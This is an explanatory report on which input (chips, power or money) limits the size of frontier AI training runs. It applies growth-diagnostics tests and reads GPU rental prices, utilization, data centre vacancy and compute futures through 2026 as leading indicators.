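# Leading indicators that the binding constraint on AI training scale has shifted

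## What limits the size of a training run

During training, a program works through large amounts of text, images or solved problems and adjusts an AI model's internal numbers until its outputs improve. Developers measure the size of a training run by its compute, the total amount of arithmetic it takes, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). More compute has generally produced more capable models, so the leading companies have kept increasing it. Compute in frontier training runs, those that produce the largest models of their time, has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

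Growth at that pace takes specialised chips, electric power and money, in quantities that suppliers cannot produce on demand. The chips are mostly GPUs, a term that originally meant graphics processors and is now used loosely for all AI accelerators. Usually one of the three inputs runs short first. That input is the binding constraint, because only more of it would allow a larger run. Governments have a practical reason to know which input it is. Faster permits for power lines will not enlarge a training run if developers cannot pay for the chips, and a cap on chip sales will not shrink one if the buyer has no power to run them. By autumn 2026 many observers held that the constraint had moved from chips and power to money, a claim that is fairly hard to test.

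### From GPUs to compute

Four numbers fix the compute of a run:

compute = number of GPUs × peak speed of each × share of that speed achieved × length of the run

Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a large 2024 model, on 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs for 72 days, according to the research institute Epoch AI. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP) a second at the usual 16-bit precision, so at full speed the cluster would have done about 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. The run used 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly 40% of that peak. Waiting for data, communication between chips and breakdowns accounted for the rest.

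A developer can increase any of the four factors. Achieved speed cannot exceed 100% of peak speed, so it can rise by at most a factor of 2.5 from Llama's level. Peak speed rises with each chip generation, and an H100 works about twice as fast if the developer accepts the lower precision of 8-bit numbers. Runs can also last longer, but a developer who trains for a year finishes with year-old methods, which limits how long a run can usefully be. In a later white paper with EPRI, a research body of the electricity industry, Epoch AI found that run length had grown by 26% to 50% a year and expected 10% to 20% a year through 2030, with many runs already past 100 days. The fourth factor is the number of GPUs, and larger clusters have accounted for most of the growth in training compute in recent years.

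Each of those GPUs needs space in a building with enough power to run it. The H100 draws up to 700 watts, but Epoch AI puts the figure at 1,700 watts including the rest of the server, the network, cooling and distribution losses. Llama's 16,000 GPUs thus needed 27 megawatts (MW) of installed capacity. A GPU that arrives before its building has a grid connection can't be used for training and ages in storage.

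The developer, or the cloud company that rents it the machines, also has to pay for the GPUs well before the finished model earns anything, using money from profits, shareholders or lenders. At the 2024 price of about $30,000 each, the Llama cluster's GPUs cost about $480 million.

### The smallest term wins

Since each GPU needs all three inputs, the largest cluster a company can run is the smallest of three numbers:

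GPUs running = the minimum of (chips deliverable, power ÷ power per GPU, money ÷ cost per GPU)

A hypothetical company is planning one large training run. Its suppliers can deliver a million GPUs. Its sites have 1.2 gigawatts (GW) of power, and each GPU uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking. The company can raise $40 billion, and each GPU costs $45,000 installed.

| Input | Available | Needed per GPU | GPUs allowed | GPUs allowed if power rises to 1.5 GW |
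| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Power | 1.2 GW | 1.5 kW | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Money | $40 billion | $45,000 | about 889,000 | about 889,000 |

With 1.2 GW of power, the company can afford 89,000 more GPUs than it can run, so power limits the size of the training run. With 1.5 GW, the limit is the company's budget, which covers 889,000 GPUs.

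*Why do we need diagnostics?*, by the development consultancy OPM, defines the shadow price of a constrained input as the change in the objective that results from a change in that input. Here the objective is the size of the run. At 1.2 GW, another 100 MW lets the company run about 67,000 more GPUs. If they run for 100 days at the speed and efficiency of Llama's H100s, they add 2.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than eleven times what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used for GPT-4, the leading model of 2023. At 1.5 GW, another 100 MW adds nothing, so the shadow price of power is zero. Another $1 billion, which would have added nothing at 1.2 GW, now adds about 22,000 GPUs.

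Above 1.33 GW, the training run is limited by money rather than power. A new substation's extra 300 MW could supply 200,000 more GPUs, but the run grows by only 89,000 because there isn't enough money to buy the rest.

In this example, money became the binding constraint because power stopped being one. The company's lenders did not become more nervous and its budget did not shrink, so an analyst who watched only credit markets would have missed the shift. The binding constraint can change because the old one eases or because a new one tightens, so the analyst has to follow all three inputs.

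### Four tests for a constraint nobody can see

Companies do not publish the three terms of their minimum. Development economists have long faced much the same problem with whole countries, where investment may be low for want of skills, roads, credit or honest courts, and all of them look bad at once. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco proposed in 2005 that a government should search for the shortage that costs it the most growth and deal with that, an approach known as growth diagnostics. Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner (2008), in *Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice*, set out how to carry the search through. As Lippolis (2022), in *Diagnostics for Industrialisation*, summarises their logic, an input is likely to bind if:

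- its shadow price is high;
- easing the shortage raises output noticeably;
- firms go to trouble and expense to bypass it;
- firms that need little of it are the ones that thrive.

The World Bank's *Dani Rodrik on camels and economic growth* quotes a well-known illustration of the thriving test from an essay by Hausmann. Of the few animals that do well in the Sahara, many are camels and very few are hippopotamuses, which suggests that water is the scarce resource.

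Carried over to AI training, the tests would give roughly these symptoms:

| Test | If chips bind | If power binds | If money binds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High shadow price | Rents rise even for older GPUs | Buyers pay a large premium for a site with power today | Lenders charge AI borrowers far more than similar firms |
| Easing raises output | A new packaging plant opens and clusters grow soon after | A substation starts up and stored GPUs go to work | A large share or bond sale leads straight to new orders |
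| Costly bypass | Developers design their own chips or make do with worse ones | Developers build their own generators or split a run across distant sites | Developers pay with shares, or have suppliers lend them the price |
| Low users thrive | Developers with an in-house chip pull ahead | Developers with more efficient chips, or in regions with spare power, pull ahead | Cash-rich companies keep building while those that live on debt stop |

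The price test is the quickest to apply and the easiest to get wrong. Santos and Hani (2021), in *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth*, warn that observed prices are uninformative when someone rations the good, as with a subsidised electricity tariff during power cuts or an interest rate under a legal ceiling. Similarly, in AI, a utility may quote the same tariff to a customer it can connect this year and to one who must wait five years, so the scarcity shows up in the wait, not the tariff. If a chipmaker allocates its output to favoured customers at list price, that price will not reveal a shortage either. The analyst then has to estimate the shadow price from other evidence, such as the length of the queue or what buyers pay to skip it.

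A company's decision to bypass its usual source of supply is much better evidence of a shortage when the bypass clearly costs more. Amazon contracted for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its data centre campus in Pennsylvania, which could be a response to a crowded grid. However, Epoch AI gives the main motives for deals of this kind as saving on connection charges and securing a reliable supply, and a company might want both even if it expected no shortage.

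Watching what happens when a shortage eases is probably the most trustworthy of the four indicators because it comes closest to the definition of a binding constraint. It is also slow, since someone has to add a large amount of one input while the others stay fixed, and then the clusters have to be built.

It is hard to tell whether money is the binding constraint. *Finance as the Binding Constraint to Growth* (Cheston, Cunningham and colleagues), which draws on more than a decade of practice in growth diagnostics, concludes that a finance constraint is often harder to disprove than to prove, and that finance has had more attention than it deserved. Almost any firm would build more if money were cheaper, so complaints about its cost are weak evidence of a constraint. The paper also notes that large and sophisticated financial systems can still fail to fund good projects, because lenders know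 less about a project than the borrower does. The depth of American capital markets therefore does not rule out a finance constraint.

Growth diagnostics distinguishes between two reasons for weak investment, which are that finance costs too much or that investors expect too little in return. A company that cuts its spending because banks have turned it down is short of money. If it has plenty of cash but cuts spending because it doubts that a larger model will be profitable, another $10 billion would not make the training run any larger. The two cases can look identical in a spending forecast, but borrowing costs help to tell them apart. High interest rates with many would-be borrowers suggest a shortage of funds, while low rates with few borrowers suggest a shortage of worthwhile projects.

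All four tests measure relative scarcity. Santos and Hani insist that an input binds only when it is scarcer than the inputs used with it. GPUs can be expensive, late and the subject of constant complaint, and still not bind if power is scarcer. Lippolis also reports a criticism that the method identifies the present constraint but is little help in predicting the next one. The table above can be used to diagnose the current constraint, but early warning needs measures that change before the clusters do.

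### Where the minimum breaks down

In practice a developer can often spend money to get around a shortage, but the formula assumes that no input can replace another. Suppose the invented company, limited to 1.2 GW from the grid, can add its own gas turbines at $2,500 per kilowatt, the capital cost Epoch AI gave in 2024 for a gas plant with carbon capture (without it, about $900). Each GPU beyond the first 800,000 then costs $48,750 instead of $45,000. The company spends $36 billion on the GPUs it can run from the grid, and the remaining $4 billion buys about 82,000 more, with the turbines to power them. Its total of 882,000 is within 1% of the number it could buy if money were the only limit.

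The grid is as congested as before, but the shadow price of grid power has collapsed. Another 100 MW from the utility saves the company $250 million in turbines, which is worth about 5,000 GPUs, against 67,000 when there was no way round. Ten per cent more grid power would add some 6,000 GPUs, and ten per cent more money about 82,000. Both shadow prices are now above zero, so "the" binding constraint has to mean the input whose increase would help most, and here that is money. (The sums leave out fuel and assume that the turbines arrive in time.)

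Developers can also make do with fewer GPUs by training for longer, though their methods will be more dated by the time the run ends. More efficient chips reduce the power a run needs. Splitting a run between sites lets a developer use several smaller grid connections instead of one large one, as Google reportedly did for Gemini Ultra. This requires very fast links between the sites, but Epoch AI thought their cost would be modest compared with that of the run.

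Several inputs can also limit a training run at the same time. If the invented company has 1.5 GW and $45 billion, then chips, power and money each limit it to exactly a million GPUs. More of any one input then adds nothing, so a search for a single binding constraint will fail. Real planners aim for this balance because nobody wants to pay for idle power. Lippolis reports a relevant objection from the economist Rodríguez, who asks why a government should remove one constraint completely when it could halve two.

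The limit on a training run varies by company and country. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that a single developer might hold 10% to 40% of the world's data centre GPUs, and a company at the top of that range with its own cash faces different limits from a start-up that rents. Export controls can leave a country short of advanced chips even when it has spare power capacity.

The binding constraint depends most of all on the time allowed. Over the next six months, a company can do little about any of the three. Mason and Jayadev argue that in whole economies, supply constraints limit how fast output can change more than they limit its level. AI infrastructure seems similar, in that suppliers can build a great deal of almost anything given several years and enough money. Epoch AI thought that gas and solar plants could be built in under two years, and that a developer willing to pay could substantially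 expand its power supply three to five years after deciding to. So the same company may be limited by power for next year's run and by money for the run four years out. Any claim about the current bottleneck therefore needs to specify the company, place and date.

### What the 2024 estimates left open

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (Epoch AI, 2024) is the best-known attempt to quantify the limits on training runs. It separately estimates the largest run that each of four possible limits would allow by 2030.

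| Limit in 2030 | Assumed supply | Largest run allowed (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, several linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (word fragments or the equivalent) | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delays inside the computation | none | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

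Taking these constraints together, Epoch AI judged that a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. That is some 10,000 times the compute used for GPT-4 and in line with fourfold annual growth. Epoch expected power to bind first and chips next, but it also considered power easier to expand, because the energy industry is less concentrated than chipmaking and has expanded on that scale before. Newspaper accounts of a "power bottleneck" tend to omit that power is easier to expand.

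The 2030 run would be 5,000 times larger than Llama's, but its power demand would grow by less. Epoch AI expected chips to become four times more efficient, lower precision to double that gain, and runs to last three times as long, which together would cut the power needed by a factor of 24. The run would therefore need about 200 times Llama's 27 MW, or roughly 6 GW. In their later paper, Epoch AI and EPRI put the largest runs of 2030 at 4 to 16 GW, though they did not model in detail whether the power industry could supply that much.

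These are physical ceilings for 2030, as estimated in 2024. Epoch AI said it did not assess whether companies would spend the hundreds of billions of dollars needed to reach them. It estimated two of the three numbers in the formula above and assumed that the third was large enough.

Bengio and colleagues came to a similar view two years later and made the assumption explicit. They thought neither energy nor chip production was likely to stop the growth of compute before the end of the decade, "if investment is sustained". They said nobody knows whether it will be, and that this is a major reason AI capabilities in the coming years are uncertain. By their account, frontier runs already cost about $500 million in computing, the next generation would cost $1 billion to $10 billion, and companies may cut back sharply if revenue falls short of expectations. They also listed the scarcity of evidence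 on real-world constraints as one of the field's main gaps.

The chapter's headline figure is that training compute could grow 125-fold by 2030 without meeting hard limits in energy, chips or data. The chapter also says that fivefold annual growth would give about a 3,000-fold increase. Fivefold annual growth compounds to 125-fold over three years and 3,125-fold over five, so the two figures look like the same trend over different spans. Anyone quoting either figure would need to check its starting year.

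Neither work can therefore settle whether money has become the constraint. But they make it less likely that physical limits will stop the largest developers before 2030, which raises the odds that any earlier halt would come from a shortage of funding or a loss of confidence in the returns.

### Five questions to put to any signal

Nobody outside the companies can observe the three terms directly, so analysts have to rely on leading indicators, which are measures that change before the thing they help to predict. Analysts can identify most of the large differences in quality between these indicators by asking five questions.

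- How long is the publication lag, the time between an event and the release of the figure that records it?
- How long is the lead, the time between the signal's movement and the change in training compute that it foretells?
- How often has it given a false alarm, a signal of a shift that never came?
- Does it measure frontier training, or all AI computing?
- Who can distort it, and who would gain by doing so?

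The warning an analyst gets from an indicator is its lead over training compute minus its publication lag. A figure that moves nine months before training compute and is published four months late gives five months' notice. One that moves only three months before, with the same publication lag, gives no notice, however accurate it is, though it can still confirm a shift that other evidence suggested.

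False alarms matter especially because real shifts are rare. If the constraint changes once in two years and an indicator signals a shift every quarter, at least seven of its eight alarms are false, even if it never misses a shift. Formal methods can score the trade-off between missed shifts and false alarms, but simply counting past alarms is enough to rule out many indicators.

Indicators of what limits frontier training can also reflect demand for inference, the running of finished models for users, because the same GPUs, substations and bonds serve both. Epoch AI and EPRI estimate that training accounts for only about a third of AI power use. GPU rental prices can therefore rise because a chatbot has become popular, even in a year when no training runs have grown.

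Some distortion is deliberate, as when a company talks up its spending plans to impress investors or a supplier hints at shortages to hurry its customers. More of it comes from people acting sensibly in their own interest. A developer who asks three utilities for the same gigawatt, planning to take whichever answers first, triples its apparent demand for power without lying to anyone.

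## Reading GPU rental prices and utilization

A developer that needs more computing this month can rent GPUs that are already running but cannot build a data centre in time, so rental prices react to a shortage within days or weeks. Several firms publish these prices daily or hourly, while most companies report their spending once a quarter. However, "the price of an H100" can mean different things, and in October 2026 it could be $2.74 or $5.97 an hour.

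### One chip, several prices

Four kinds of price are in circulation:

- *Spot* prices are for capacity available now. They are often the lowest, because the owner may be able to take the machine back at short notice.
- *On-demand* prices are for machines that a customer rents by the hour and keeps as long as it likes.
- *Contract* prices apply to customers who commit for anything from a few months to five years, often with a deposit.
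- *List* prices are the ones a provider posts in public, whatever its customers really pay.

Three H100 prices from October 2026 show how much this matters. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the first two, and Westenberg's *Is Compute the New Oil?* (2026) gives the third. Neoclouds are smaller companies that rent out GPUs and pay for them mostly with debt.

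| What the price measures | Dollars per GPU-hour |
| --- | --- |
| Completed rentals at neoclouds, 16 October | 2.74 |
| Median of 36 advertised on-demand rates, 12–18 October | 3.53 |
| Amazon's list price for GPUs reserved in blocks | 5.97 |

Each index provider covers a different part of this market. Ornn, a start-up founded in 2025, uses only completed spot transactions, according to ICE, an exchange operator that plans to base futures on Ornn's index. Silicon Data publishes indices of hourly rental prices for the H100 and the B200, a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. CME Group (2026), another exchange operator, chose Silicon Data's indices for its own futures, but its announcement does not include a formula. Around the start of December 2026, S&P Global Energy, whose Platts service has long published reference prices for power and gas, added daily assessments of on-demand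 and interruptible rental prices for four Nvidia chips.

None of these covers much of the contract market, where most of the volume is. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) describes the research firm's monthly survey of more than 100 providers, buyers and sellers about one-year H100 contracts. The firm takes the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile and checks the answers against real transactions, including a few it arranged itself. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* explains the firm's hourly composite, a weighted average of prices across the cloud market in which the hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft) count for more than the neoclouds. The firm rejects implausible jumps, carries old prices forward when a source stops reporting, and blends in each new survey reading gradually. These steps keep the series steady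 but make it slow to register a sudden shortage.

In March 2026 the two series moved in opposite directions. The composite slipped from $2.83 in February to $2.80, which on its own would have suggested a calm market. But the range for one-year contracts rose from $1.80–2.35 to $2.00–2.70, an increase of 13% at the midpoint in one month, and the on-demand column listed "sold out" instead of a price.

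The disagreement comes from how providers sell. They usually fix an on-demand price and let the number of free machines vary, so a shortage first shows up as a lack of free machines. According to SemiAnalysis, posted prices often change only after the contract market has moved. The firm considers the one-year contract the most sensitive sign of tightening, because demand from large buyers spills over into it. SemiAnalysis sells contract data, so it has an interest in this claim, but it also produced the series that missed the shortage.

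Tunguz (2026), a venture capitalist, holds the opposite view, that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days. His example is the B200, which rose on Ornn's index from $2.31 in early March to $4.95 six weeks later. He expected it to settle above $5 over the summer, and Digital Citizen's *nvidia a100 h100 and b200 rental prices rise* puts it at $5.50 to $5.80 in August. For the H100, contract prices seem to have moved first. One-year contracts rose above $2 in late January, and the large jump in spot prices came only around May, so neither series should be read alone.

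### The H100 from 2023 to November 2026

Accounts of the H100's rental price often start from a peak of about $8 an hour in early 2024. SemiAnalysis' price history has lower figures for that quarter, with a composite price of $5.78 and one-year contracts at $2.50 to $3.10. The $8 figure was probably an on-demand price at the expensive end of the market. Comparing it with the one-year contract price of $1.70 in October 2025 gives a fall of 79%, but one-year contract prices themselves fell 39%.

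| Period | Composite | One-year contract, range | Midpoint |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 | $2.98 |
| First quarter of 2024 | $5.78 | $2.50–3.10 | $2.80 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 | $2.00 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 | $1.70 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 | $1.78 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 | $2.35 |
| April 2026 | none | $2.10–2.70 | $2.40 |

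The later readings come from other series, so they show the direction of prices more reliably than the level. In May 2026 Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* reported that the H100's rental price had risen 63% in a month, based on Ornn's data. In August the chip rented for between $2 and $3. On 16 October the transaction index stood at $2.74, down 1.8% over a week but up 4.6% over 30 days. By 28 November the H100 was at $2.95, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That article calls its figures "implied" prices and names no index, so part of the increase from $2.74 may come from a change of measure. In the same week the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory, rose 14.7% to $6.88, while the B300, the most expensive of the four chips the article covers, fell 5.7% to $10.85. Weekly moves of that size are best ignored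 until a second index confirms them.

Renewal prices show a similar pattern with less noise, since the same customer rents the same machines. In March 2026 SemiAnalysis found owners renewing H100 contracts at the rates agreed two or three years earlier. In November the neocloud IREN said it had contracted H100s to a leading AI developer at double the original price, according to Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*. Nvidia also reported prices of up to twice the original for multi-year renewals of its Hopper generation (the H100 and H200), according to IT之家's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨*. Both companies profit from the impression of scarcity and are likely to choose their best examples.

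Such numbers are easily misreported. In October 2026 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published charts of Ornn's prices in a blog post, and two press reports on the post gave different increases since January. Asianet Newsable reported that H200 rents had risen 160% and H100 rents 35%, while iXBT's *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gave 143% and 54%.

*Charts of the Week* (Sternstein, 2026) includes one chart of rents since the start of the year and another that compares rents with steady depreciation over six years. In the second chart, rents are 9% to 143% above the depreciation line, depending on the chip. Those are the lowest and highest of iXBT's figures, so iXBT evidently presented the depreciation-adjusted numbers as price rises.

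| Chip | Rise in rent since January 2026 | Rent above six-year depreciation line |
| --- | --- | --- |
| H200 | 160% | 143% |
| B200 | 120% | 111% |
| RTX PRO 6000 (workstation chip) | 65% | 73% |
| H100 | 35% | 54% |
| A100 (the H100's predecessor) | some rise | 9% |

The 35% rise for the H100 also fits the other evidence. Digital Citizen puts the H100's January rent at just under $2, and 35% more than that is about $2.70. A 63% jump in one month is consistent with a rise of only 35% over ten months if the price fell before the jump or after it. iXBT reports that the H100 was about 23% below its January level during the first quarter, though that figure may be unreliable given the mix-up over the charts.

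### Why a flat price is already a high one

An old GPU competes with newer ones that do more work per hour. If a new chip rents for $6 an hour and does four times the work, nobody should pay more than $1.50 for the old one. As the new chip becomes plentiful, its rent falls, which lowers the old one's rent too. Wear contributes little to this decline. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) cites a research cluster that physically replaced 0.36% of its A100s and 0.82% of its H100s a year, and notes that Google Cloud switched off its last P100s nine years after their launch.

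Many cloud companies write off a GPU in equal yearly amounts over five to six years, which gives a rough benchmark for its rent:

expected rent = starting rent × (1 − months elapsed ÷ 72)

In early 2024, a one-year H100 contract was priced at $2.80, which is where the line starts. By October 2025, 20 months later, the line had fallen to $2.02, and the actual price was $1.70, 16% below it. By March 2026 the line had fallen to $1.83, and the actual price was $2.35, 29% above it. If the price had stayed at $2.80 for those 25 months, it would have ended 53% above the line, and an analyst watching only for a price increase would have missed the gap.

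Straight-line depreciation is an accounting convention that probably overstates the value of old chips. *Mind The GAAP Again* (2026) compares it with the Bitcoin that a mining rig can still earn, which falls much faster in the early years, and predicts the same pattern for AI hardware. Sternstein concedes that the A100 and H100 have spent more time below the six-year line than above it, and dates the real change to April 2026.

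Another explanation for high rents, offered by chip owners, is that old GPUs have become more useful. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* argues that free-to-download models keep older chips in demand because the models are cheap to run on rented hardware. Nvidia's and SpaceX's chief executives made a similar case in October 2026, as Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore* reported. Better software lets a chip produce more per hour, but that alone cannot keep an old chip's rent high if new chips are easy to get, since customers would move the same work to the new ones. There must also be a shortage or a rise in the cost of new servers, to which higher memory prices contributed in early 2026. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, which owns one of the largest stocks of Nvidia chips, attributed the value of old chips to the shortage. Feeley (2026), in *Millions Watched Zuckerberg Sip A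 Guinness. Nobody Heard What He Said Next*, quotes him saying that even an H100 was worth more than a year earlier, as "compute continues being constrained".

GPU rents normally fall, so a falling rent is harder to interpret than a flat one. In October 2024, the newsletter Latent Space interpreted the rapid drop in H100 rents as a small bubble deflating. Its later article *H100 prices are melting UP* defends that interpretation as true for its time and notes the strong rise in rents since December 2025. Meanwhile, the training compute of frontier models kept growing, so anyone who had concluded in 2024 that money or demand was about to limit training would have been wrong.

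### What an hour of rent pays for

Customers rent chips that are already paid for, installed and connected to power. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) notes that owners rarely move a rack once it is in place, so the new price when a contract ends is for an hour of computing. The owner can switch the rack off instead of renting it out, which sets a floor on that price. The ceiling is below what it would cost the customer to produce the hour itself.

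A shortage of chips, power, or money for building raises the ceiling on rental prices, because customers cannot get their own chips, have nowhere to plug them in, or cannot fund the construction. According to SemiAnalysis, server makers raised prices so steeply in early 2026 that some operators slowed or dropped their projects, and the missing capacity tightened the rental market further. A rising rental price therefore shows that computing is scarce, but not which input is in short supply.

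If the companies that rent GPUs were running short of money, rents should fall. The high rents of November 2026 therefore make a general shortage of money among these companies unlikely, though lenders could still be holding back the builders of data centres.

To learn more from the hourly price, an analyst has to split it into its parts. Jensen Huang of Nvidia puts the cost of a gigawatt of AI computing at about $50 billion, and Elon Musk puts it at $30 billion to $50 billion. Zuckerberg mentioned "15 billion a gigawatt", which Feeley takes as the whole cost. The calculation below assumes it covers only the building and its power equipment, because that fits Huang's figure better. SemiAnalysis equates 50 MW with about 24,000 GB300s (a recent Blackwell chip), or 480,000 per gigawatt. At Huang's $50 billion, the investment per GPU is about $104,000. The other assumptions in the table are illustrative.

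| Part of the price | Assumptions | Dollars per GPU-hour | Change that would add $1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chip, with server and network | $35 billion per GW, written off over 5 years | 1.66 | 60% dearer |
| Powered space | $15 billion per GW over 15 years; electricity at 7 cents a kilowatt-hour | 0.38 | 3.6 times as dear |
| Cost of capital | 8% a year on half the outlay, the average amount outstanding | 0.48 | a rate of 25% |
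| Total | Every hour rented; no staff or repairs | 2.52 | |

IREN reported a five-year contract at $22 million a year per megawatt. At the GB300's density, that is $5.23 per GPU-hour, about twice the cost in the table. Most of the excess is a scarcity rent, a payment for owning a working combination of inputs that others cannot assemble quickly. Interest rates have little effect on the price. IREN has lately borrowed against GPUs at 6% to 9.5%, and going from the bottom of that range to the top adds only 21 cents to the hourly cost. Lenders who lose confidence are more likely to refuse a loan than to charge 25%, so a shortage of money would stop projects from starting but barely change the capital part of the rental price.

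Chips and powered data center space have separate markets, so comparing their prices can help show which is the binding constraint. If it is chips, buyers will pay a premium for uninstalled GPUs, whereas if it is power, those GPUs will be hard to find space for and empty powered halls will be expensive. According to Silicon Data figures reported by Multiplayer.it, sellers were asking 158% of the original price for second-hand B200s in October 2026, which suggests that chips were the constraint. However, Cape Fear Advisors found that the loan agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale, three companies that rent out GPUs, forbid them to sell their GPU servers in the ordinary course of business, so the few that are resold may not be typical.

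Rents for powered space also rose in 2026. SemiAnalysis listed data centre space among the things whose prices had spiked by March, alongside memory, cables and gas turbines. Because both parts were rising, the split does not identify a single binding constraint for that year, but it can show when one part stops binding. If rents for powered space stay high while second-hand GPUs drop below their original price, chips are probably no longer a binding constraint.

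### Full halls and idle chips

Since on-demand prices seldom move, much of the information about demand comes from the share of machines in use, which SemiAnalysis calls the best frequent indicator of demand in the on-demand market. Its evidence from March 2026 is mostly anecdotal. Half the providers it asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left, and customers had already booked all capacity due to open before August or September. Analysts can track this booking horizon, which was then five or six months and shortens as soon as supply catches up.

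Statements from suppliers are much less useful. Blockworks' *Friday charts* reported that in November 2025 Huang said cloud GPUs were "sold out", and Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said six-year-old A100s were still fully used. At the time, one-year H100 contracts were near their lowest price on record, at $1.45 to $2.00, and on-demand H100s were still available. A year later, when rents were far higher, Kress again said all capacity at cloud companies was fully used. Nvidia may have anticipated the shortage, since rents began to climb within three months of the first statement, but claims it makes in both weak and strong markets can't be used to distinguish between them.

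Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, was more informative in November 2025, when he said the company had chips in stock that it could not plug in because it lacked powered buildings. Together, his remark and Huang's statement fit what a power constraint should produce, with every installed GPU busy and others in storage. A company also has less reason to invent idle stock than to boast of full use. Still, Nadella was describing one company at one moment, and cloud companies don't publish regular counts of their uninstalled GPUs. The premium on second-hand B200s a year later suggests that any surplus was gone by then, at least outside Microsoft.

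Data centre vacancy is the nearest thing to an official utilization figure. In the first half of 2026, it was 1.4% in the eight main North American markets, and tenants had already leased more than 80% of the capacity under construction. The property firm CBRE released these figures in September, more than two months after the period ended, as 半导体产业纵横's *机房紧缺，资本反而开始“挑剔”数据中心？* (2026) reported. Because vacancy is based on leases, a leased hall without electricity does not count as vacant. A low rate therefore doesn't show whether halls are full of working GPUs or still waiting for a substation.

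Order backlogs have the same weakness on a larger scale. SB Energy, a developer backed by the Japanese investor SoftBank, disclosed in September 2026 that it had leased out 8.8 GW of data centre capacity. Of that, 0.8 GW was under construction and none was in operation, and every tenant was an affiliate of SoftBank or OpenAI. Such a backlog reflects what a few connected companies hope to use several years from now. SB Energy postponed the marketing of its share sale the same month, so a company with a full order book can evidently still have difficulty raising money.

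### High bids without supply in China

The Shanghai Metals Market, a price-reporting firm that began with metals, publishes daily rents for GPU servers in Chinese regions. In September 2026, its top price for a server with eight H100s in the Yangtze River Delta passed 87,000 yuan a month for the first time. That is 15.1 yuan per GPU-hour, or about $2.25.

The failed bids are more interesting than the price. Early that month, one customer offered 100,000 yuan a month for a three-month rental and found no server. Another offered 90,000 yuan each for 16 servers, 27% more than a similar customer had offered in July. This second customer would take servers anywhere in the country and would accept ten of the newer H200 servers instead. SMM concluded that deals now depended on availability rather than price.

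Even the failed bid was only about $2.60 per GPU-hour, roughly what an H100 cost at an American neocloud that month. Someone who compared only the quoted rents would have concluded that H100s were easier to get in Shanghai than in the United States. The quotes come from a thin market, where a handful of servers can set the day's index, and 18 of SMM's 19 series did not move on the day in question. Because servers are rationed this way, unfilled bids measure the shortage better than quotes do.

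The price of uninstalled hardware shows which input is scarce. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* reports that a B300 system worth about $600,000 elsewhere sold for $2.8 million in China in October 2026. American export controls bar such systems from China, and Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners abroad to reserve at least 51% of their services for non-Chinese customers. Because the price doesn't include a building or power supply, a premium that large is about as clear a sign of a chip constraint as prices can give. The premium is specific to China and has a legal cause, so it is not evidence that factories are running out of capacity. Rental prices there, as elsewhere, also reflect both training and inference, and SMM notes that larger or longer rentals do not yet get a discount.

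### Futures as a forward signal

These prices are all current. Futures, which are contracts that set a price today for something at a later date, could indicate where the market expects prices to go. In May 2026, ICE announced cash-settled futures based on Ornn's index, subject to regulatory approval. In August, CME Group announced H100 and B200 futures based on Silicon Data's indices. Each contract covers a month's rent, and trading is planned to start on 5 October, also subject to review.

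In theory, compute futures should be a good guide to what traders expect. Traders can buy a barrel of oil now and store it, which ties the futures price of oil closely to today's price. GPU time can't be stored, so its futures price for next autumn should depend on the supply and demand traders expect then, plus some payment for risk. An analyst would compare that price with the depreciation line. On that line, a chip halfway through a six-year life should lose a third of its rent over the following year, so a futures price equal to today's rent would mean that traders expect a worsening shortage to offset the chip's aging.

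Existing contracts already allow a crude version of this exercise. IREN reported its five-year price of $22 million per megawatt alongside more than $40 million on a shorter contract. If the rent starts at $40 million and falls in a straight line to zero over six years, it averages $23 million over the first five, close to what the five-year customer pays. This suggests that both sides expected rents to fall from a very high level as the GPUs aged, without a worsening shortage or a glut. The comparison is loose because the five-year customer also prepaid about 90% of the cost of the GPUs, which should earn it a discount, and the two contracts may not be for the same chip.

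Futures would share the main weakness of the rents they settle against, since a high price for 2027 would not show whether traders expect a shortage of chips, power or money. Semafor names the neoclouds as natural sellers because they need protection against falling rents, and heavy selling could hold futures prices below the rents people expect. A trader with a large position would also have a reason to manipulate the underlying index, which is easier when few rentals go into it. *Ornn AI calls for existing CFTC framework to regulate compute derivatives* (Lai, 2026) reports that Ornn has advised American regulators to keep the existing protections against manipulation and distorted settlement. Until futures have a record of steady trading, the spread between short and long rental contracts is probably the better forward signal.

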